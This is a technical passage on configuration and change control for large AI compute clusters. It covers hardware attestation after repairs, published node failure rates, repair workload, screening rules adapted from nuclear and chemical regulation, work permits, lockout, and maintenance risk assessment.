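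After a legitimate repair, a machine no longer matches its signed list. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that defines the list's standard format, addresses this with a "delta" certificate, which refers to the original list and states what has changed. The illustrative procedure below applies that idea to a failed network adapter. No standard prescribes it in this form.

1. Before the work, staff compare the node with its current signed list and resolve any difference. Otherwise the new certificate could make an old, unexplained part look legitimate.
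2. They check the spare adapter's serial number against the supplier's own record.
3. After the swap, they read the components again. Exactly one serial number should have gone and one should have appeared. Any other difference stops the process.
4. Someone other than the technician signs a delta certificate with the two serial numbers, the date and the job number.
5. The checking software combines the original list with the delta and confirms that the result matches the node.
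6. The record marks the old adapter as removed, so that staff will notice if it turns up in another machine.

This procedure is harder to apply to larger repairs. On IBM's older cluster, Vela, one of the main causes of crashes was the board that carries the GPUs, and replacing a fully populated board would change eight GPU serial numbers at once. If the repair replaces the part that holds the TPM, the link to the original list is lost and the machine needs a new list. The procedure also depends heavily on who holds the signing key. A certificate signed by the operator protects against a dishonest warehouse but not against the operator itself.

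### How often parts fail, and what the figures count

Published failure figures for AI clusters can appear to differ by a factor of hundreds, mostly because the people who compile them count different things. Some count job interruptions, in which a calculation stops or has to restart. Others count exclusions, which keep a node out of certain jobs. Still others count repairs, which are attempts to fix something, perhaps only by resetting it, or replacements, which put a different part in the machine. Only a replacement always changes the list of serial numbers, although a repair can change firmware or cabling.

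Gershon and colleagues count hosts, which are whole servers, and each Vela host has eight GPUs. Over two years, about 2 per cent of hosts crashed in an average month, and 5 per cent in the worst case. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as 2 to 5 per cent of nodes a month, which makes the average look like the bottom of a normal range and the worst case look like the top.

When a GPU board or the links between GPUs failed, the server left the cluster, and the vendor usually fixed or replaced it. IBM's own staff could replace a bad memory module. But the 2 per cent excludes faults that slow a server without crashing it. In one case, a power fault in a single node slowed a 96-node training job almost threefold. The figure also excludes the most frequent problem, a slowdown in the connections inside a server, which a reset fixed at least 95 per cent of the time.

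Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failure events in 55 days on a newer, smaller cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 nodes. That is about 15 events a month for every 100 nodes, seven times IBM's average, but the events include cases of poor performance, and several of the error types usually require only a reset or restart. Some nodes also failed more than once, so the figure isn't the percentage of nodes that failed.

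In the same cluster, the total depends on what is counted. Lablup found 21 failures in 14 stoppages when it counted each node separately, and 23 runs that ended abnormally when it counted from the side of the training software. Neither figure is a count of replaced parts. Staff replaced one GPU on 17 November 2025, after its memory had been repairing itself more and more often for weeks and the server had then stopped recognising the GPU. It had produced no error of the kind that the company used to detect failures, so an operator that searched only for those errors would have missed the replacement.

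Exclusions measure something different, which partly reflects the operators' judgement. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Staff kept suspect nodes out of large jobs by giving them small ones to run. But they rarely did this with one node that had failed twice in a day. Most of its absences occurred because each large job needed only 60 nodes and the scheduler happened to choose others.

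Shou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfinitePOD*, measured how many nodes were out of order at the same time. In a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, over 160 days, an average of 3.83 per cent of eight-GPU nodes were faulty at any given moment, or about 14 of 360. For 99 per cent of the time the share was no higher than 7.22 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper refers to a 160-day job on 10,000 GPUs, so the size of the cluster behind the figure is slightly uncertain.)

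A share at one moment can't be read as a monthly rate. In a steady cluster, the share of nodes out of order equals the rate of new faults multiplied by the average time each fault lasts:

share faulty = new faults per node per day × days per fault

If 2 per cent of nodes failed each month and 3.83 per cent were out on average, the average fault would last nearly two months. At 5 per cent a month, it would last 23 days. Either duration is possible if repairs wait for the vendor, but the two clusters probably also differ in reliability and in what their staff call a fault. For comparison, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* that GPU nodes on Delta, a system at the University of Illinois, were unavailable only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

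Delta also shows why error counts are a poor estimate of repair work. Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 GPU errors in 855 days, after merging repeated messages. Of these, 38,905 were memory errors of a single type, and one GPU produced 99 per cent of them. That faulty GPU therefore accounted for around 60 per cent of all the errors but needed at most one replacement.

Repairs are hard to count because they can fail. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) models a cluster in which software first tries to fix a server, people take over if that fails, and the operator retires servers that keep failing. It gives illustrative repair times of half an hour for an automated repair and three days for a manual one. Either kind of repair can leave the fault in place, and a wrong diagnosis can send the wrong server for repair. One fault may therefore produce several repair records, including one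 for a healthy server.

Sources give two totals for interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used up to 16,384 GPUs. Lablup reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, while Pattabiraman and colleagues report 466 failures for the same period. According to Meta's own report, the other 47 were planned interruptions, for purposes such as firmware upgrades. Those 47 may be the most relevant to change control, because a firmware upgrade can change the approved configuration and a crash usually doesn't.

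### The workload at 100,000 accelerators

With eight accelerators to a node, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 nodes. If 2 per cent of the nodes need work each month, that is 250 jobs, or about 8 a day; at 5 per cent, it is 625 jobs, or about 21 a day. The 5 per cent rate was IBM's worst case, so it is better for planning a bad month than for estimating a year's work.

The calculation assumes that each crashed host leads to one job, which no published figure confirms. A restart may resolve some crashes, and some faults that never crash a host still need a technician. The calculation also leaves out work on switches, power and cooling. It still gives the best available rough estimate of how often someone will open a node, because IBM describes what usually happened after the most common crashes.

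The next table applies each published rate to 12,500 nodes. The figures in its last column are calculated on the assumption that a large cluster would behave like the small one.

| Cluster | What the figure counts | Reported | At 12,500 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Vela | Hosts that crashed in a month | 2% on average, 5% at worst | 250 or 625 a month |
| 504-GPU cluster | Failure events | 17 in 55 days on 63 nodes | About 61 a day |
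| 2,880-GPU cluster | Nodes faulty at one moment | 3.83% on average | About 480 at once |
| Llama 3 training | Unexpected job interruptions | 419 in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs | About 47 a day |

These rows should not be added together, because the same fault can appear in several of them. A single faulty GPU could interrupt a job, count as a failure event, crash a host and leave its node among the 480 out of order before a technician changed any part.

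Newer designs put four GPUs in a node instead of eight, which would double the number of nodes but not necessarily the work. Shou and colleagues note that most faults in their data came from GPUs, and they treat each GPU as failing independently. On that assumption, a four-GPU node fails about half as often as an eight-GPU node. If GPUs also caused most of the failures behind IBM's 2 per cent average, 25,000 smaller nodes failing at about 1 per cent a month would again produce 250 jobs.

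At 8 to 21 jobs a day, nobody can hold a meeting for each one. However much approval a routine job needs, staff have to keep the record current. Even 8 jobs a day is about 3,000 a year, each with serial numbers to read, cables to check and perhaps a certificate to sign.

### Changes that nobody makes by hand

Many changes in a cluster are logical, meaning that the equipment stays in place while its role, settings or route through the network changes. For example, software constantly moves work between nodes. On its Vela cluster, IBM kept about 10 per cent of nodes in reserve so that a job could restart on healthy ones.

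Reassigning a node usually doesn't weaken its protections, but this depends on where the node goes. IBM runs separate clusters for training models and serving them to customers, partly because the two have different security requirements. A node that moves from one to the other may need different protections even if none of its parts or cables change.

Li and colleagues, who work mostly at Huawei, describe software that drops a failed chip from a running AI service. On 80 chips, this cut recovery time from 83 seconds to about 10. Recovery takes about 53 seconds if another chip has to take over the failed one's role and load part of the model from disk. The failed chip stays in its slot and may never rejoin the service. The inventory is still correct, but one fewer chip is running the service, which would matter for proposals such as a limit on how many accelerators may work together.

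Other logical changes can switch off or bypass a protection without anyone entering the room. Firmware updates are one example, since staff can usually install them over the management network. On Blue Vela, that network connects to the servers, the switches and the power units. In the example rack, someone could remotely disable the tap by turning off power unit 2, or change a switch setting so that two isolated networks could exchange traffic.

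Optical switching makes the cable record less informative. Shou and colleagues propose placing small optical switches in the transceivers, the plugs that convert between electrical signals and light at the ends of a fibre. When a node fails, its neighbours switch to a backup fibre in less than a thousandth of a second. Both fibres stay plugged in where the record shows them, but if the verifier's tap is only on the usual fibre, it will capture nothing while the traffic takes the backup. The entry for a tap in such a network has to list every route the traffic could take.

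Software can also change how much traffic each link carries without changing a switch. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) measures the speed of each path between GPUs during training and replaces the communication plan when a link slows down. On a prototype with eight GPUs, the replacement took about 12 milliseconds and did not interrupt training. Replacing the plan does not disable any protection, but a verifier who monitors a few links could see their traffic change sharply for an innocent reason. Without a log of the plans, it would be hard for the verifier to distinguish this from an attempt to avoid the monitored links.

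The record needs to cover firmware, switch settings, power controls and possible optical routes as approved items, as carefully as it covers cables. Routine job scheduling can go in an automatic log. Recording every restart as a configuration change would make the few entries that affect a protection hard to find.

### When the record falls behind

Lablup's cluster is a small, well-documented example of a record that wasn't updated after a repair. Staff replaced some hardware but nobody renewed the associated GPU licences, so the affected nodes couldn't rejoin the pool. The training job needed 60 of the 63 nodes, and with too few available, automatic restarts failed for hours. The company later switched to floating licences, which any GPU can use.

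The mistake was easy to find because it stopped the job. An outdated serial number or cable entry is harder to notice because the cluster normally keeps running. Floating licences also have a drawback that may not matter to Lablup but would matter to a verifier. Unlike a licence tied to one chip, a floating licence doesn't reveal that the chip has changed, because it works just as well in a chip that nobody recorded. If regulators ever require licences in accelerators, as some researchers propose, operators with daily failures will have good reason to ask for floating ones.

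A wrong entry misleads people at every later stage. If the record still shows last year's firmware, a reviewer may approve a spare with that firmware as a replacement in kind, which would undo a security fix. If the record wrongly shows the tap on power unit 1, staff will protect the wrong feed during electrical work. A test after the repair will compare the node with a false description, and even a perfect signed report from the device is useless if the list of expected values is out of date. An outsider who checks a sample of nodes would find mismatches but could not tell what they mean.

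Delay alone can cause much of this. An AI operator that copied the 30-day limit in CIP-010 could have 250 nodes with outdated entries in an ordinary month, or 625 in a bad one, and still be within the limit. A better deadline would be before the node returns to service, when the technician still has the old part and can read its label.

Small lapses in recording also build up. Suppose the operator does 3,000 jobs a year and staff forget to record one in a hundred. After a year, 30 nodes will differ from the record. If an intruder has altered one more, it will be one mismatch among 31, and staff who have already traced several to forgotten paperwork are likely to assume the same about the rest.

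## Deciding which changes need approval

Screening is the first check on a proposed change, and it determines how much review the change needs and who must approve it. Most proposals deserve only a few minutes, so the screener has to pick out the few that could disable a protection, often from a one-line description by someone who wants to start work. American nuclear plants, American chemical plants and British nuclear sites all have legal rules for this decision. The test for sorting changes differs in each, and none of the rules was written for AI clusters.

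### Screening in six steps

The procedure below combines parts of those rules with the configuration record. It is illustrative, and no regulator prescribes it for a cluster.

1. Describe the change. The proposer names the equipment, its present state, its intended final state and any temporary state in between. "Replace node 3" is too vague to check. "Replace node 3 with the same model and firmware, and return its 13 cables to the same ports" is good enough.
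2. Find the protections it touches. The screener looks up each component in the map of protections and adds any that the work itself will interrupt, such as a seal on the rack door.
3. Decide whether it is a replacement in kind. The new part has to match the approved specification, including its firmware and connections.
4. Assess the effect. The screener considers what the change will do if it works as designed, and what it could do if someone plans it badly or makes a mistake during the job.
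5. Assign the approver. The worse the possible result, the more senior and independent the approver should be. Nobody approves their own proposal.
6. Set conditions and an expiry date. The approval lists the tests to pass and the people to tell. It lapses if work has not begun by a certain date, and it gives a removal date for anything temporary.

Screeners search for protections before deciding whether a change is a replacement in kind, because installing even an identical part can interrupt a protection. Replacing power unit 2 in the example rack can interrupt the tap that depends on it, and a screener who began with the third step might never look up that tap.

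### The American nuclear rule

A US federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the owner of a licensed nuclear plant make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first. The owner compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses how it would withstand a range of accidents.

*Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), a late draft of a handbook from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, sets out the order of work. Engineers first establish that the change is safe and effective. They then check whether a more specific rule governs it, as one does for maintenance and for changes to security and emergency plans. From the remaining changes, they screen out any that could not adversely affect a function the safety analysis relies on. The NRC accepts that these changes skip a full evaluation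 because only an adverse change could meet the criteria for a licence amendment.

Changes that do not screen out get a full evaluation against eight criteria. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the continuously updated online version of the code as it stood on 9 July 2026, the owner must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed;
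2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident already analysed;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make possible an accident of a different type from any already analysed;
6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any already analysed;
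7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material; or
8. depart from the method of calculation that the safety analysis used.

A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits in the licence, always needs a licence amendment. If a change doesn't alter these specifications and meets none of the rule's criteria for prior approval, the owner can proceed but must record its reasons and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. NEI describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review, not a final determination of safety. A change that meets none of the criteria may still be a bad idea, so engineers are supposed to check for that beforehand.

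The rule does not define "more than minimal". The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2021) endorses the final version of the NEI handbook as generally acceptable, with some clarifications. Under the handbook, engineers usually rely on judgement. If the effect is so small or uncertain that they cannot reasonably conclude the likelihood has changed, the effect counts as negligible and the change passes.

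For effects that engineers can calculate, NEI's *Use of Risk Insights to support 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2020) quotes numerical examples from the handbook. In these examples, a change passes the first criterion if it makes an accident no more than 10 per cent more frequent, or if the accident's frequency stays below one in a million per year. It passes the second if it makes a component no more than twice as likely to malfunction. A change must meet both limits. Doubling the chance that an emergency diesel generator fails would pass the second criterion, but it could fail the first by making a total loss of power over 10 per cent more frequent.

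For consequences, the measure is radiation dose. A draft appendix for new plants by NEI (2011) limits the increase to a tenth of the remaining margin:

largest allowed increase = 0.1 × (regulatory guideline value − current calculated dose)

If the guideline value were 25 units and the calculated dose 10, one change could add 1.5 units. The new dose would also have to stay within a separate guideline for that accident.

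The NRC warns that the handbook's examples do not automatically fit every plant, so an owner has to check that an example applies before using it. NEI, however, found that engineers typically used only the examples, and wanted to remind them that they could use other methods.

The rule may soon become more flexible. The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use calculated plant-wide risk to show that a change meets the first two criteria. They would calculate how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large, early release of radioactive material would follow. They would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of protection. The proposal would also loosen the eighth criterion for owners with an approved programme for checking their computer models. Neither revision appears in the July 2026 text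 of the rule.

An AI operator could borrow the structure of 10 CFR 50.59, but it would first need something like the safety analysis report, stating which thefts, intrusions and failures the facility is meant to withstand and what each protection contributes. Without that, the operator could not judge whether a change might create "an accident of a different type". Most of the nuclear criteria also concern radiation and accidents, so they would not cover a cable that exposed a model's weights to theft.

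### Chemical plants and British nuclear sites

The chemical-plant rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), exempts only replacements in kind. OSHA does not grade other changes or require its own approval for any of them. The employer must decide who authorises a change, so two plants can send the same valve change to managers of very different rank. A modification large enough to alter the plant's recorded safety information also needs a safety review before start-up. OSHA's published text lists no amendment after 2013.

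British nuclear sites grade modifications by their safety significance. Licence Condition 22, which is legally binding, requires the operator to do this and to document why each modification is safe. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require the operator to stop a large job at a set stage and wait for ONR's formal consent before continuing. The condition does not prescribe particular grades, but *LC22*, an ONR guide for inspectors reissued in shorter form in April 2026, describes four that an operator might use. The last column of the table below adapts them to a cluster and is not part of the guide.

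| ONR's category | Possible result of a badly planned or badly executed change | ONR's involvement | Illustrative approver in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or A | Substantial increase in radiological risk, with possible significant harm off site | Usually approves beforehand | Head of security and an independent reviewer |
| 2 or B | Significant but less serious increase, mainly on site | Receives notice | Heads of engineering and security |
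| 3 or C | No significant increase in risk; minor hazard in the building | Normally none | Shift manager |
| 4 or D | No effect on nuclear safety | Presumably none | Standing approval for a class of jobs |

The guide tells inspectors to check that operators grade a change by its unmitigated consequence, which means assuming that no safety system limits the harm. Some operators may take limited credit for an existing safety system if it is proven and the change clearly does not affect it.

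Under the American nuclear test, an engineer compares the plant before and after the change, so an improvement can screen out of further review. British engineers instead consider how bad things could get if the job went wrong, so even a real improvement can land in the top category. The British approach is the safer basis for choosing an approver for an AI cluster, because upgrades to security equipment are usually meant as improvements, and a mistake in one can leave the equipment useless. But it gives a high grade to nearly everything near an important protection, so senior people may end up signing for work they have no time to read.

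The three regimes treat replacing a part with an identical one differently. OSHA exempts it, and an American nuclear plant handles it as maintenance. In Britain it counts as a modification, because the licence condition's definition includes replacements and repairs. It can go in a low category, but the operator still has to classify every swap, which makes it harder to install an altered part under an exemption.

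Safety rules also tend not to cover theft. NEI points American plants to a separate regulation for changes to security plans, and ONR has separate guidance on security equipment and procedures, which it compares to its guidance on Licence Condition 22. In a cluster, one cable can affect both safety and security, so it makes sense to screen changes for both together.

### Four changes to a cluster

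The following decisions apply these rules to invented jobs. They do not state existing law, and an operator with different protections could reasonably choose different approvers.

The first job is to swap a failed accelerator for one of the same model with the same firmware. The technician breaks a seal to reach it, and the checking software requires a signed report from the old chip. The finished node will match its specification, so this is a replacement in kind. A standing approval for such replacements can cover it if the shift manager confirms that the job fits. The job needs no design review, but controls on people and parts still apply. Permission should expire at the end of the shift, and the node should stay out of service until the record has the new serial number. If a verifier relies on the seal, someone must tell the verifier that the seal has been broken.

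New firmware on network cards needs more attention, even though nobody opens a rack. The update counts as a modification because the new version departs from the approved configuration. It affects attestation, because the list of expected versions has to change, and it may affect any traffic filter that runs on the card. With ten fast adapters per node, as in IBM's Blue Vela, a cluster of 12,500 nodes has 125,000 cards, and a fault in the new version would be in all of them at once. ONR tells inspectors to look for this kind of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly independent protections.

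The heads of engineering and security are the likely approvers for the firmware. They could approve it for 20 nodes first and release it to the rest only after tests. The approval should also set a limit on how long the cluster may run two versions, because the checking software has to accept both during that time, which could let an attacker keep an old, vulnerable version in place.

Suppose next that a team wants to run cables between a group of training nodes and a group that serves customers, which have so far had separate networks. Every cable is of an approved type, so an inventory of parts would show nothing unusual, but the connection is new, which makes this a modification. It could let an intruder who got into the customer-facing group reach the model in training. That resembles the fifth criterion in 10 CFR 50.59, an accident of a different type, because any analysis based on separate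 networks would not have covered it. The connection might also let the two groups work on a single calculation, which would matter if an agreement limited the number of accelerators working together.

The head of security and an independent reviewer should approve the cabling. Any verifier that relies on the separation should also have to consent. The team can lay the cables in the meantime, but the switch ports should stay disabled until everyone has agreed. The physical size of a change is a poor guide to how much approval it needs, since replacing a whole rack with an identical one could need less senior approval than plugging in one of these cables.

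The last job, replacing a firewall, belongs in the top category by ONR's standard of unmitigated consequence. The firewall filters network traffic to isolate a test environment, where staff run software they do not yet trust, from the rest of the cluster. If someone loads the wrong rules, or leaves out the device and joins the cables directly, that isolation is lost. Under a before-and-after comparison, the change would probably count as an improvement instead, because the new model is faster and better supported.

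The head of security and an independent reviewer are the likely approvers for replacing the firewall, and the manager of the test environment has to agree to stop work there during the replacement. The approval should require the link to stay disconnected until a test shows that the new firewall blocks a set of forbidden connections. Even an identical firewall would need most of these steps, because it arrives without the old one's rules and provides no protection until someone loads them.

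### Changes that avoid the right review

Temporary changes often outlast the reason for them. ONR applies Licence Condition 22 equally to temporary and permanent modifications. For temporary ones, it expects labels on the equipment, a defined time limit, criteria for an extension and regular management reviews of whether each change is still necessary. A time limit works only if its expiry triggers some action. In a cluster, software could safely disable a temporary network link on its expiry date if the link carries nothing vital. It should not automatically cut off a temporary pump or power feed. If one of those is overdue, it should be escalated to a more senior manager than the one who set the limit. Each extension should be screened afresh, because a reviewer may reasonably have accepted a risk for one weekend that would be unacceptable for a year.

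Requiring approval first is harder when a repair is an emergency. OSHA's management-of-change paragraph makes no exception for emergencies, while ONR allows urgent modifications, with rapid assessment and independent verification where necessary. A cluster operator can separate the decision to make equipment safe from the decision to return it to use. Anyone on duty should be free to make equipment safe, for example by cutting power to a leaking rack. But at least one qualified person who is not doing the repair should agree, even if only by telephone, before equipment goes back into use in an unapproved state.

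Approval after the fact is a weak check because the repair already seems to work when the reviewer sees it. The temporary pipe at Flixborough appeared to work for two months before it failed. Reviewers therefore need the authority to order a repair undone, and emergency permission should expire quickly, perhaps at the end of the next working day. If the full review has not approved the repair by then, the operator restores the approved configuration or takes the equipment out of service.

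A team can also make a large change to a cluster through several smaller jobs. To join the two groups of nodes, it could submit one job to install a cable tray, another to lay spare cables, a third to enable some switch ports and a fourth to update the routes. Each looks minor, and the team may mean no harm, since engineers routinely divide work into stages. ONR tells inspectors to check that operators have not inappropriately subdivided higher-category modifications, and it suggests an overarching "master" proposal for staged work. The screener's best defence is to require the intended final state at the first step and to grade every stage by that state. Anyone hiding the purpose will leave the final state out, so the screener should also search the register for other recent jobs on the same equipment or between the same two places.

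Cumulative change is harder to catch because there may be no plan to discover. Under the US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59, the safety analysis report is treated as including changes the owner has already evaluated, so each new change is compared with the plant as it now is. If every change raised the frequency of the same accident by the full 10 per cent, the frequency would more than double after eight changes (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), even though each change was minimal. The dose rule compounds in a similar way. Each change can use a tenth of the remaining margin, so seven changes could leave less than half of the original margin.

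That is a worst case, since NEI reports that most changes at a plant raise neither the frequency of accidents nor the likelihood of malfunctions, and the dose guideline cannot gradually rise. But a cluster goes through many more changes than a power plant, and some of its limits are shared across nodes. If approved replacement parts gradually added 200 watts to each of 12,500 nodes, without triggering an alarm at any single node, the cluster would draw another 2.5 megawatts, and backup power sized for the original load might no longer be enough.

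OSHA requires chemical plants to revalidate their whole hazard analysis at least every five years, which catches accumulated changes whatever their cause. Five years would be too long for a cluster with about 3,000 repairs a year. A better approach is to keep a running total against each shared limit, such as power, cooling or the number of routes into a protected network, measured from the last full review rather than the last change. When the total reaches a set fraction of the margin, the next change needs a full review, however small.

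### Approving routine jobs as a class

Requiring approval for every node repair would probably not bring a large cluster to a halt, even though it may need 8 to 21 repairs a day. If every repair waited a day for approval, an average of 8 to 21 extra nodes would be idle, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a cluster of 12,500. A week's wait would idle about 1.2 per cent at the higher rate. If each review took one person an hour, the reviews would occupy between one and three people.

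Small clusters have fewer spare nodes to cover for those awaiting approval. Lablup's training job needed 60 of its 63 nodes, so four nodes waiting for signatures would have stopped it. For a large cluster, the more serious risk is probably reviewer inattention. A reviewer who sees 3,000 nearly identical requests a year is likely to start approving them without reading them, and will then miss the one that joins two networks.

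The usual solution is to approve routine jobs as a class and review the rest individually. For example, an approval for accelerator swaps might cover one part number and one firmware version from named suppliers. It could exclude racks that hold a verifier's equipment and allow work on only one node per rack at a time. A cap of 30 jobs a day would leave room for a month with unusually many failures, but someone would have to investigate a sudden surge. The approval would expire after 90 days unless the original approver renewed it. Software would compare each node before and after the swap and keep it out of service if it found any difference other than the expected change of serial number.

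Automatic withdrawal is the attractive part of the idea but also the part most likely to fail. Suppose that one check in a hundred fails for an innocent reason, such as a mistyped serial number. In a month with 250 jobs, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. An operator that withdrew approval for the whole class after any failure would do so nearly every month, and several times in a bad one. Staff would soon start restoring the approval without investigating, or ask for a way around the check. If innocent failures fell to one in a thousand, the chance would drop to about 22 per cent, which is much more manageable. Operators therefore need good records before they introduce strict withdrawal rules.

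Until the records are that good, the operator could withdraw the approval in stages. The operator would hold back any node that failed a check and suspend the approval for other parts from the same delivery until someone explained the failure. The whole class would lose its approval if nobody could explain the failure within a day, or if it affected a protection. Only the original approver could then reinstate it, since the shift manager, who needs the nodes back, has too much reason to accept a convenient explanation. This would let most repairs continue, although a saboteur with access to spare parts could still stop them by deliberately causing failures.

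Existing rules only partly support this arrangement. OSHA's exemption for replacement in kind works like a class approval with no daily cap or expiry date. Jobs in ONR's lowest categories get less review, but someone still has to classify each one. Neither system includes automatic withdrawal, so neither shows how this arrangement would perform with several repairs a day.

It is also unclear how many repairs would qualify. If nine in ten did, a small team could properly review the one or two a day that remained. If only half did, ten or more could need individual review on a bad day, and the temptation to widen the class would be strong. Widening the class changes a protection, so the approver should be at least as senior as the one required for the most dangerous job that the wider class would exempt from individual review.

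## Coordinating the work while a protection is out of service

An approved job can still be unsafe to start. The screener judged it days or weeks earlier, probably without considering other jobs, and another crew may since have switched off something it depends on. High-hazard industries manage this with work permits and locks on energy sources, and American nuclear plants also assess the jobs' combined risk.

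### Work permits

A work permit authorises named people to do one job in one place for a limited time. *Safe maintenance permits to work in isolation*, a guide from Northern Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, HSENI, lists what the form should contain, including the exact location, the identity of the plant, the work and its limits, the hazards, the precautions and the arrangements for suspending the job. The form should also refer to any related permits, which the two permits for the pump on Piper Alpha did not do.

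In a hypothetical job, a crew replaces a pump in cooling loop A of a data hall that also has a loop B. Before signing and issuing the permit, the shift manager walks to the valves with the crew leader to confirm they mean the same loop, and she checks that loop B is running properly. The permit allows work from 08:00 to 14:00, lists the valves and the breaker that must stay shut, and names the crew leader as the person responsible.

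If the job outlasts the shift, the outgoing and incoming leaders meet at the pump and the incoming leader signs for the job. *Why are permit to work systems important?*, from the British regulator HSE, says crews should leave an unfinished job in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next shift. If the crew has to wait for a part, the shift manager suspends the permit but keeps it on display in the control room, because loop A is still empty even though nobody is working on it.

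To close the permit, the crew leader declares the work finished and the people and tools clear. The shift manager then inspects the loop herself before anyone refills it. If the crew finds that a second pump needs replacing, they need an amended permit. According to *Permit to Work Guidance* (2023) from SafeContractor, a firm that accredits contractors, only the authorised originator may amend or cancel a permit.

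British employers who follow HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* will normally be doing enough to comply with the law, though following it is not compulsory. HSE also warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe, so a shift manager who signs twenty permits at her desk provides very little protection. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* lists failures including wrong information on the form, unauthorised staff running the system and plant handed back in an unsafe condition.

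### Locks and tags

Workers use lockout to prevent anyone from starting a machine or releasing its stored energy while they work on it. To lock out a pump, for example, the crew leader opens its breaker, closes the valves, fits a padlock to each and keeps the keys. He drains the pressure from the pipe and then tries to start the pump to confirm that the power is off. If four people are working on the pump, each fits a lock, so nobody can restart it until all four have finished.

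In the United States, OSHA's lockout/tagout standard, 29 CFR 1910.147, took effect in January 1990. *OSHA The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) 1910.147*, a summary in the trade magazine ISHN, lists the main duties. Each lock must identify its user, and only that person may remove it, with a limited exception. The employer must inspect its procedures at least once a year and follow extra provisions for contractors, groups and shift changes.

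A tag is only a warning label. *Lockout Tagout FAQs*, from the safety-sign maker Accuform, notes that tags are easier to remove than locks and give less protection. If equipment can be locked, an employer may use a tag instead only if its tagging programme protects workers as well as a lock would, as ISHN's *OSHA Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout) Standard* explains.

The standard covers the cooling pump, but much of the electrical work in a data centre falls outside it because a separate part of the regulations covers electrical hazards in ordinary building installations (OSHA, 2019). An operator therefore needs to know which rule applies before writing one procedure for mechanical and electrical work.

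A lock also controls only the energy source it is attached to. At Daejeon, workers had disconnected one of eight battery racks, and a padlock on that rack's breaker would not have isolated the other seven. In a cluster whose power units accept commands over the management network, one technician can switch off an outlet in software and another can switch it back on from a different building. A crew working on equipment powered by such an outlet should unplug the cable or lock a breaker upstream.

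### Assessing the risk of maintenance

A permit covers one job and a lock covers one energy source, so neither shows the state of the whole site. The NRC found this gap at American nuclear plants in the 1990s, when its inspectors identified a substantial number of maintenance configurations that the plants had not assessed for safety, including some that significantly raised risk (NRC, 1997). In 1998 the NRC proposed that plants assess the cumulative effect of all the equipment out of service.

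The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4), requires the plant to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before maintenance. The plant may limit the assessment to equipment that matters significantly to public health and safety. An industry guideline, NUMARC 93-01, describes how to comply. Under an older edition on the NRC's website, limits already in the plant's licence mostly cover the removal of a single item, so the assessor needs to consider only unusual outside conditions, such as a storm or an unstable grid. When several items are out at once, the plant has to assess the combination.

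The assessor asks how many other systems can do the same job, how long the equipment will be out, how likely it is to be needed during that time, and whether the work itself could cause an event that requires it. The assessor also considers the condition of the remaining equipment. If a spare pump has been vibrating for a week, for example, that is a reason to keep the main one in service.

Plants with a computer model of accident risk can put a number on the combination. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for its inspectors, gives the formula:

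added probability of core damage = added frequency per year × hours ÷ 8,760

The added frequency is how much higher the frequency is during the work than it would be with nothing out for maintenance. Under the guideline, normal work controls are enough if the added probability stays below one in a million. Between one and ten in a million, the plant should take extra precautions. Above ten in a million, the plant should not normally enter the configuration voluntarily.

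Suppose, with invented figures, that two pumps can each cool the same equipment. Taking out either one raises the frequency of core damage by 5 in 100,000 per year. Taking out both raises it by 1 in 1,000 per year, because each pump is the other's backup. If each job lasts four days, doing one job alone adds about 0.5 in a million to the probability of core damage, which needs only normal controls. Doing both jobs at once adds about 11 in a million, which the plant should avoid. Doing one after the other adds about 1.1 in a million in total, a tenth as much.

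### Time limits

The same formula gives a time limit. In this example, the added probability would reach one in a million after about 175 hours with one pump out, but in less than nine hours with both out. A limit set for one job alone can therefore be far too long when another job overlaps with it.

The technical specifications in a nuclear plant's licence also limit how long particular safety equipment may be out of service. If a temporary alteration made for maintenance will last more than 90 days with the reactor running, the guideline says to screen it as a change under 10 CFR 50.59. For fire, the guideline has a table based on how many ways remain to avoid core damage. If none remains, normal controls are enough for a configuration lasting less than three days. The plant should take extra precautions if the configuration will last 3 to 30 days, and avoid it if it will last longer.

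A plant may also consider whether it could restore the equipment before needing it. In a data hall, an operator would compare the time to refill loop A with the time the accelerators could run without cooling. If refilling takes 40 minutes and the hall overheats in five, loop A is unavailable even if a crew is ready to refill it.

Limiting the time a protection is out of service works less well against theft than against equipment failure. Pumps fail at random, so halving the time without a backup roughly halves the risk. A thief who knows the schedule can wait for the gap, and an hour when door openings go unrecorded may be enough. Shortening the gap still helps, but an operator should not assume that risk falls in proportion to time and argue that a short gap in security needs no guard.

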